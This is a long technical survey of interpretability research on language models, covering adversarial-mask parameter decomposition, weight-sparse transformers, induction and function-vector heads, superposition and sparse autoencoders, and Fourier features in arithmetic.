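Random masks miss some of these mistakes because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant pieces each move the score of some token by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3. The worst masks keep every piece that raises the score and remove every piece that lowers it, which changes the score by 5. VPD therefore runs an "adversarial" search for damaging masks by gradient ascent, repeatedly nudging the masks in whatever direction makes the predictions worse.

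Training minimises five quantities at once:

| Term | What makes it large | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Predictions that change under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Predictions that change under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Many important pieces at the same position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important at a great many positions | 0.0001 |
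| Leftover | Pieces that don't add up to the original matrix | 10,000,000 |

The reconstruction terms measure change by KL divergence, which is the average number of extra nats needed to encode symbols drawn from the original network's predictions using the altered network's predictions.

The importance term sums gᵖ, where p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the term at the start but about 0.40 at the end, so training pushes small importances to zero.

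The frequency term is meant to discourage two unrelated jobs from sharing one rank-one piece. If a piece is important at s positions, the term adds s log₂(1 + s). It adds 9,967 for one piece that is important at 1,000 positions, but a total of 8,969 for two pieces that divide those positions evenly. The importance term alone would be the same in both cases.

### From toy models to a language model

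VPD is the third version of this idea. Some of the same researchers introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in early 2025 and tested it mainly on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used rank-one pieces, which take less compute, and trained a network to estimate each piece's importance. It checked those estimates only with random masks.

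*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the successor method to transformers. In a toy model that copies repeated sequences, the method recovered the expected two-step copying circuit. In GPT-2 small, removing one or two rank-one pieces made "golf" less likely after a prompt about Tiger Woods and had little effect on unrelated facts. The paper covered only part of GPT-2 and included no adversarial test.

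Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They had trained the model on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. They left out the table of token vectors, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of the weights.

Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, and on average 205 of those are important at any one position. The number in use varies by layer, with 3,709 in the first and 848 in the second.

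Splitting the matrices into pieces reduces how many numbers are involved in an individual prediction, but not necessarily the total. Each piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and each piece of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The full list of pieces therefore contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The 205 pieces important for a prediction contain at most 0.8 million numbers, under 3% of the original matrices.

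### How much of the model the pieces capture

Here are the losses on held-out text when different sets of pieces stand in for the matrices. The last column gives the point in the original model's training, measured in computation, at which it had the same loss:

| Pieces kept | Loss, nats per token | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
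| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row matters most to someone who wants to explain a prediction from its important pieces. The gap of 0.23 nats means the right token gets about 21% less probability on average. That is a decent result for replacing every layer at once, but it looks much weaker when expressed as 12% of the training. The usual "loss recovered" score would not have shown this.

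The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a fresh search for damaging masks, which could fully remove only pieces that the importance network had rated 0. The masks shifted the model's predictions by 0.83 nats after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, by which point the output was ruined.

Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. If a network stores overlapping features, every unused one adds a little noise, and a search for the worst case can make all the noise add up in one direction, as in the example with 100 pieces. The researchers therefore make the search use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults rather than ones specific to a single sentence. They also argue that requiring complete robustness would rule out good decompositions. They may be right, but they say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness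 is enough, so the method's central test has no clear threshold for passing.

### Is it better than a transcoder?

The main alternative is a transcoder, a wide second network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few of its units active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and compared how much this and VPD raised the loss. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, and this held for all three ways they counted the parts.

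Transcoders usually learn to copy each layer's activity, though, while VPD learns to preserve the final prediction. When the researchers trained transcoders to preserve the prediction too, the best of them beat VPD, but only on the kind of input they had trained on. Some had trained on clean inputs from the original model, and others on inputs that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The clean-input transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats on clean inputs, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats on inputs with errors. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 nats across both settings. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for particular errors, which improves their predictions but makes them less useful as explanations.

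VPD also splits one feature into many less often than transcoders do. When a transcoder was enlarged from about 4,000 units per layer to 32,000, 57% of the smaller version's units had more than one close match in the larger one. When VPD had eight times as many pieces available, the figure was 2.7%.

VPD does much worse when runs with different random seeds are compared. The researchers matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another, and the average cosine similarity was 0.28. When they compared only the directions the pieces write, the average was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. If a network has one true set of mechanisms and VPD finds it, repeated runs on the same weights should agree much more closely than this.

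### Six pieces or 150?

In the web version of the paper, the researchers use the pieces to trace how the model continues "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers search for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once by switching off all the other pieces.

| Pieces kept | Everything else off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
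|---|---|---|---|
| 150, found with adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6, found without them | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to interpret. Four of the pieces carry something like "female" from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. The circuit even works for "The lady lost". But it gives the right answer more often than the whole model does, which should raise suspicion. The model also contains pathways that favour other words, and something has to suppress them. The six pieces don't do this, because the test had already switched those pathways off.

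Much of the circuit research before VPD used the same all-at-once test, and the researchers think the test probably made circuits look too small for the same reason.

They don't claim to understand all 150 pieces. Some individual findings are convincing. For example, removing one piece near the end of the model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his". The six-piece circuit for "The prince lost" also predicts "his" when they run it on the princess sentence, so "his" may be the model's default.

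The bracket circuit is messier than the bracket cells that Karpathy and colleagues saw in LSTMs. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the adversarial search keeps 158 pieces. Removing two of them, in the last two MLP layers, cuts the probability to 0.046. The lost probability goes mostly to other delimiters, such as a closing round bracket. So the model seems to store that something is open separately from which kind of bracket opened it.

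The decomposition works best in attention layers. In the second layer, one query piece is important on 97% of tokens and one key piece on nearly 100%. Together, they make several heads attend to the most recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply, while removing other query pieces made little difference. Someone who studied one head at a time would have found only parts of this mechanism and might have mistaken them for separate mechanisms.

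### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does what its label says, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. The researchers chose a piece from the third layer that is important when the model reads the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not when it reads ordinary colons. They replaced the direction this piece writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

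They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a matrix. LoRA with 947 examples did better than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in text elsewhere. With ten examples, LoRA did less damage than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that the piece's label is right, but weak evidence that people can now rewrite language models by hand.

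### Does the method work on larger models?

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one from another piece's texts, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
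|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 22% | 57% |

On the two bigger models, VPD's pieces were about as meaningful as random collections of text. Counting a piece as active only above a minimum importance, as Goodfire does, didn't change this conclusion. The result should be treated with some caution because Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, and VPD has several settings that need careful tuning for each new model.

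Cao and colleagues' method ties each piece to a feature of the model's activity and switches the piece on only when that feature is present. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final prediction, which gives a much more direct signal in a deep network. It drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Readable labels are a weaker standard than the one Goodfire set out to meet, so the two methods aren't really competing.

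The lists of pieces also get long. For GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues trained 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices, using about a billion numbers to describe 85 million weights.

### Training a model with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so a person can follow the connections directly without first choosing how to split the network into pieces.

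After every training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. All the weights can be nonzero when training starts, and the share allowed to be nonzero shrinks during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The program also limits activity, so that about a quarter of the values at each point are nonzero.

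The models learn from Python code that other language models wrote, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues add one part that isn't sparse, a full table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens (about 4.2 million entries), so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. The same table would be sensible in a small compression model trained to be readable, because counts of adjacent symbols are easy to understand but would take many weights to store elsewhere in the model.

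To find circuits, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they learned an on/off switch for every neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a part off freezes it at its average activity over the training text. Training the switches penalised both mistakes and the number of parts left on, and stopped at a loss of 0.15 nats, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

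On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only a task's circuit from the network ruined performance on that task.

### A complete circuit for closing a quotation mark

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections:

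1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. Its query is effectively constant.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

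Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and four other tokens get 0. The head then puts 97% of its attention on the mark. If the signal there is +1 for a double mark, the head copies +0.97. If the output weights are +3 for the double closing mark and −3 for the single one, their scores become 2.9 and −2.9, and the double mark gets a probability of 99.7%. A single opening mark has a signal of −1, which reverses the signs of the copied value and both scores.

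The circuit fully explains how the network does this task. Every step is visible in the weights, and one could write it as a few lines of code. But the circuit explains only part of what its two neurons and two attention channels do, since it accounts for nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Some of these parts keep the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

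Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The model should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it does. An unmatched bracket in a code comment causes the opposite error.

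Gao and colleagues found that the long-list trick also works on ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is far better evidence that we understand a model than matching its behavior on familiar examples.

### What readability costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is hardware. An H100 GPU multiplies full matrices at about 989 trillion operations a second, but its more flexible circuits, which can skip zeros, perform only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, whatever the hardware.

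If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Even the bracket counter has 283 connections to the rest of the network, plus another 1,217 for parts they left out of the description. They doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing its task beforehand. People trying to explain a whole model won't have that knowledge, so this may be a more serious obstacle than the cost of computing.

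A sparse model is also a different network from the one people want to understand. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. These two cases were hand-picked, but they suggest that some of the sparse model's signals correspond to something in the ordinary one.

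### Explanations and parts lists

So far, VPD has mostly produced a list of parts. The list covers nearly every matrix in a real language model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short labels for about 10,000 parts from examples of where they were active. But the diagrams connecting the parts show only how strongly one influenced another on one prompt. You can't calculate the model's output from such a diagram, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's computation. How parts interact when several feed into the same nonlinear neuron is largely unexplored, and nobody has explained how the importance network determines when each part matters.

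Gao and colleagues have real explanations, but only of a few behaviours. Their circuits could also leave out parts that the model uses, because their method also keeps some parts and freezes all the others together. They acknowledge that the circuits fall short of the swapping test from *Causal Scrubbing*. The problem is less worrying here than for the six-piece princess circuit, because each circuit has to work on every prompt in its task, not just one, and the bracket circuit predicted mistakes that the complete model makes.

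Researchers could use each method to check the other. If they ran a decomposition on a weight-sparse model, they would already know the nine connections that close a quotation mark. They could then see whether the decomposition finds those connections, whether it finds them again with another random seed, and how many extra pieces it has to keep because of the adversarial search.

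## Checking copying heads and superposition in large models

Decomposition and weight-sparse training have both worked best on models much smaller than those people use. Only a direct test can show whether a finding from a small network also holds in a large one. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, and superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, both have a long record of such tests.

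Three separate things can transfer from a small model to a large one. The mechanism transfers if the large model takes the same steps with the same kinds of parts. The method for finding the mechanism transfers if it still works on the large model. The explanation of why the mechanism matters transfers only if the mechanism accounts for as much of the large model's behaviour as it did of the small one's. People often take evidence that a mechanism exists in a large model as evidence that it is important there.

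### How two heads copy a sequence

A one-layer transformer can learn skip-trigrams, but it can't look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs can do this with a pair of heads.

The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its identity to the current position, so each position also records which token came before it. The second-layer head, called the induction head, compares the current token with those records, so it attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token there.

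Suppose the text is "fig oak sun elm fig". The last column uses invented attention scores of 6 for a match and 0 for everything else:

| Position | Token | Record from the first head | Attention from the last "fig" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | none | 0.002 |
| 2 | oak | after "fig" | 0.990 |
| 3 | sun | after "oak" | 0.002 |
| 4 | elm | after "sun" | 0.002 |
| 5 | fig | after "elm" | 0.002 |

The induction head raises the score of "oak". If "oak" comes next, the same steps raise the score of "sun", and so on to the end of the sequence. Karpathy and colleagues' LSTMs had no similar mechanism and kept failing on the same letters of a repeated name.

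The rule should work for any tokens, including ones that never appear together in real text. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. When the current token hasn't occurred before, these heads attend to the start of the text and add almost nothing. The weights fit the account too. In the model they analyzed, only one first-layer head noticeably affected where second-layer heads attended, and the heads it affected were the induction heads.

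Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explained how training produces this structure. For a simplified transformer and task, they proved that the weights stay within 19 dimensions throughout training and found that three of these account for the induction head's appearance. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

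### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their proposal covered heads that match similar patterns as well as identical ones.

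They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads appeared in the same period, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. One-layer models showed no abrupt rise and developed no induction heads.

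To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions. This lets a single layer do induction. With the change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than they had without it. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

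The study covered 34 models with up to 13 billion weights, but the ablations covered only the small ones. This is how the researchers rated their evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

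"Medium" seems generous for the bottom right cell, because the large models had only about 15 saved copies each, which makes it less surprising that two changes seemed to happen together. Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences and also did more abstract things. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, here a month and a fruit. These examples show that an induction head can do more than copy literally, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

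In their own measurements, the difference in loss ended up near 0.4 nats in every model with at least two layers, whatever its size. Large models are far better than two-layer ones at learning a task from a few examples in a prompt, so this measure must be missing much of that ability.

### Few-shot tasks depend more on other heads

A few-shot prompt gives several examples of a task, such as pairs of antonyms, and then a new word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes another way a model could handle such prompts. The experimenters averaged the activity of the language model GPT-J at the end of many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 while GPT-J processed a new word with no examples, the model gave the antonym 24.3% of the time, so the average seems to carry information about the task. A function vector is a more selective version that sums the average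 outputs of only the attention heads that do most to convey the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that supply function vectors in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored induction heads on repeated random tokens, much as Elhage and colleagues had tested their toy model. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

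They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. This can make an ablation hard to interpret, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry information about the task.

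Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice, the second time protecting the top 2% of the other group. They replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs, which for the largest Pythia model means about 10 to 205 of its 1,024 heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. These are the results with the other group protected:

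| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Advantage of the 500th token over the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Above a billion weights, falls about as much as when random heads are removed | Falls more than with function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights |
| Function-vector heads | Falls substantially, and by a larger margin in bigger models | Falls less, though the gap narrows with size |

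In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two groups mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Someone who studied only that model would have no reason to expect the difference in larger ones. The ablations without protection also made induction heads look more important than they were.

Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test this by blocking induction heads during training.

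### Copying still matters

Induction heads mattered more in other ablations. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of them from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing, and the examples in the prompt no longer helped much on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute earlier results of this kind partly to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads.

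That objection may not explain everything, because some tasks do consist of finding and repeating a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

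The balance also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary transformer did, especially for predictions late in a text. In all three models, removing function-vector heads reduced performance on few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did.

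*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads promote the answer the examples suggest while others suppress it. Olsson and colleagues had seen something similar in their models with more than 16 layers, where a few heads found the earlier occurrence of a token but then lowered the score of the token that had followed it.

The copying behaviour clearly exists in large models and still shows up in the test with random tokens, but the steps that produce it can differ. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method, in which an early head copies the *position* of the token's previous occurrence and a later head attends to the position after it. The claim that induction heads are important has held up least well. They matter for repeating sequences and for predicting tokens late in a text, but they don't account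 for most few-shot learning in larger models.

### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition also has a toy model, from Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The network squeezes n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )

Here x lists the features' values, x′ is the network's reconstruction, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, and can give some features more importance than others.

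Whether it helps to let features overlap depends on their sparsity, meaning how rarely they are present. Take two features that are each either 0 or 1, and a single dimension to store them in. Let W be (1, −1) and b be zero. The first feature alone gives h = 1 and the correct output, (1, 0). The second alone gives h = −1 and the correct output, (0, 1). If both features are present, they cancel and the network outputs (0, 0), for a squared error of 2.

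The alternative is to store only one feature and always output the average value of the other. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected errors are:

- sharing the dimension: 2p²
- storing one feature: p(1 − p)

Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3. Its error is about 50 times smaller when p is 0.01, but twice as large when p is 0.5.

With two dimensions, the network can store five features by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1.20 and every bias is −0.45, the outputs are:

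| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs any single feature perfectly, but when two neighbouring features occur together, it reconstructs both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 occur together, both disappear from the output, and feature 2, which lies between them and wasn't in the input, appears instead. This interference results from storing five features in two dimensions, and it is small if features rarely occur together.

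If language models store features this way, many of their neurons should respond to several unrelated things. Researchers should also be able to find clearer features as directions in a layer's activity, provided they look for far more directions than the layer has neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders, from one layer to Claude

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those directions. Given a layer's activity h, it computes

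z = ReLU( W_in h + b )

ĥ = D z

where z is a long list of feature strengths and each column of D is a feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

so that the reconstruction ĥ is accurate while most entries of z are zero. As Barez and colleagues explain, the columns of D normally have to keep a length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink z and lengthen the columns, which lowers the penalty without making the list any sparser.

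In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. They extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most were much easier to label than the neurons.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) then used the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

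The dictionary method worked on a model far larger than the one its inventors had tried it on, and changing a feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. The result is impressive, but it is only indirect evidence that Claude uses superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find readable features even where there is no superposition, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. They still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

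### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce all of a layer's activity. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the features accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be missing. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computation. Goodfire's decomposition caused a similar drop in performance, but it replaced every layer of its small model at once.

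A longer list of features can still be incomplete. About 65% of the 34 million features for Claude were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

A longer list can also change which features appear. In the one-layer model, a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one mostly for digits and another mostly for letters. Neither version is obviously the right one. Barez and colleagues describe a worse problem, called absorption. A feature for "starts with S" may stay off for the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Someone using the first feature to detect words that start with S would then miss some without warning.

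They also report that autoencoders trained with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features, though the common and clear ones are more stable. Goodfire's decomposition had the same weakness.

Even a mechanism as well understood as copying can't be explained by a few features. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Removing the five features most associated with induction cut the model's copying accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, removing the top 50 cut it by 10.1, and removing 50 random features cut it by less than one. The induction features are involved in copying, but the effect is spread over too many of them for a short list to capture most of it.

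Results on practical tasks have been disappointing too. Barez and colleagues report that researchers who already know which concept they want to detect usually do better with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, than with an autoencoder. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Autoencoders remain useful for exploring a model when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because a probe can't find a concept without labels.

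Some features may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues showed that several language models place the days of the week around a circle. A position on a circle needs two coordinates, and moving from Monday to Tuesday is a rotation rather than an increase along one direction. An autoencoder can still describe the circle with several directions, but someone reading the labels of those directions one at a time could easily miss the circle.

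Researchers built the tool hoping that undoing superposition would turn a model's activity into a complete list of meaningful parts. In large models, it has given them millions of labels that are often useful, but they have no good way to tell which parts are missing.

### Does interference explain scaling laws?

Superposition could also explain why language models' loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as the models get larger. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used a version of Anthropic's toy network to study whether interference between features could be the cause.

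They start from the fact that two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If a network stores all its features in overlapping directions, the error from interference should therefore fall roughly as 1/m, halving when the width m doubles. This holds for many distributions of feature frequencies. If a network stores only the most common features, its loss depends instead on how often the missing ones occur.

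They then examined four families of open language models. The directions representing different tokens overlapped about as much as the theory predicts. After subtracting the loss that no model could avoid, they found that the remaining loss fell roughly as m to the power −0.9, close to the toy network's exponent of −1.

This is a much better test than finding another readable feature, because the toy network predicted a number that could have been wrong. But it doesn't prove that interference causes the loss, because wider models usually have more layers and weights too, and other theories also predict smooth curves. A more convincing experiment would change how much the features overlap in a language model of fixed size and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

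### Computing with overlapping features

A network has to combine features as well as store them. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained toy networks on a simple version of this problem. The network receives 100 inputs, exactly three of which are on, and has to determine for each of the 4,950 pairs whether both inputs are on. It has 1,000 neurons, so it can't give each pair its own neuron.

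Theorists had already designed networks for this task. In most of their designs, each neuron connects to only a few inputs, which limits interference from the rest. Training instead produced neurons that each connect to all 100 inputs, with only two weight values per neuron, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others.

For any particular pair, this divides the neurons into four groups. The table gives one neuron's output from each group, with a bias of 0.05 and ignoring all the other inputs:

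| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, but the output layer averages over many neurons in each group, which cancels much of it. The network uses the same neurons for every pair but groups them differently each time.

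Newgas calculates that this design has less error than the theoretical one when few inputs are on, but the design breaks down as more come on. With ten or more on, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, particularly when they had no more neurons than inputs. The task's inputs and outputs are also not in superposition, and the output layer is very large, so the network is short of neurons but not of weights. A language model may not work the same way, so researchers would need to look for the pattern in its weights.

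The result is still a problem for anyone hoping to find a small circuit for each operation. Even when Newgas provided enough neurons for each pair to have its own, training spread every answer over all of them. Removing any one neuron from such a network would make every answer slightly worse, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that none was important.

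## Checking arithmetic and character counting in large models

Small and large networks both learn to add numbers and to break lines of text, so researchers can compare their mechanisms step by step. They can ask separately whether two networks do the same task, use the same representation, and follow the same algorithm. Two people who add 36 and 59 in decimal share a task and a representation, but they use different algorithms if one carries the ten and the other counts up from 59. A large model can likewise do a small model's task with a different representation of the numbers, or use the same representation with a different algorithm.

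### Numbers on circles

Toy networks learn modular addition by placing each number on several circles and adding angles. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for similar circles in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. They first trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right.

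They then examined how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers, and found that a few waves accounted for much of the pattern. For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and one with a period of 10 raises those of all numbers ending in 8. Slower waves raise everything in the neighbourhood of 108. To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow ones (with periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the layers' outputs. These are the accuracies that remained:

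| Layers changed | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLP layers left the last digit correct but made the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100. When fast waves were removed from the attention layers, the answers were off by less than 6. The model therefore seems to estimate the size of the answer and work out its last digit separately.

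The circles come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums, it reached only 94.4%, often missed by one, and had no strong fast waves. The smallest GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when given fixed number vectors from a model already trained on text.

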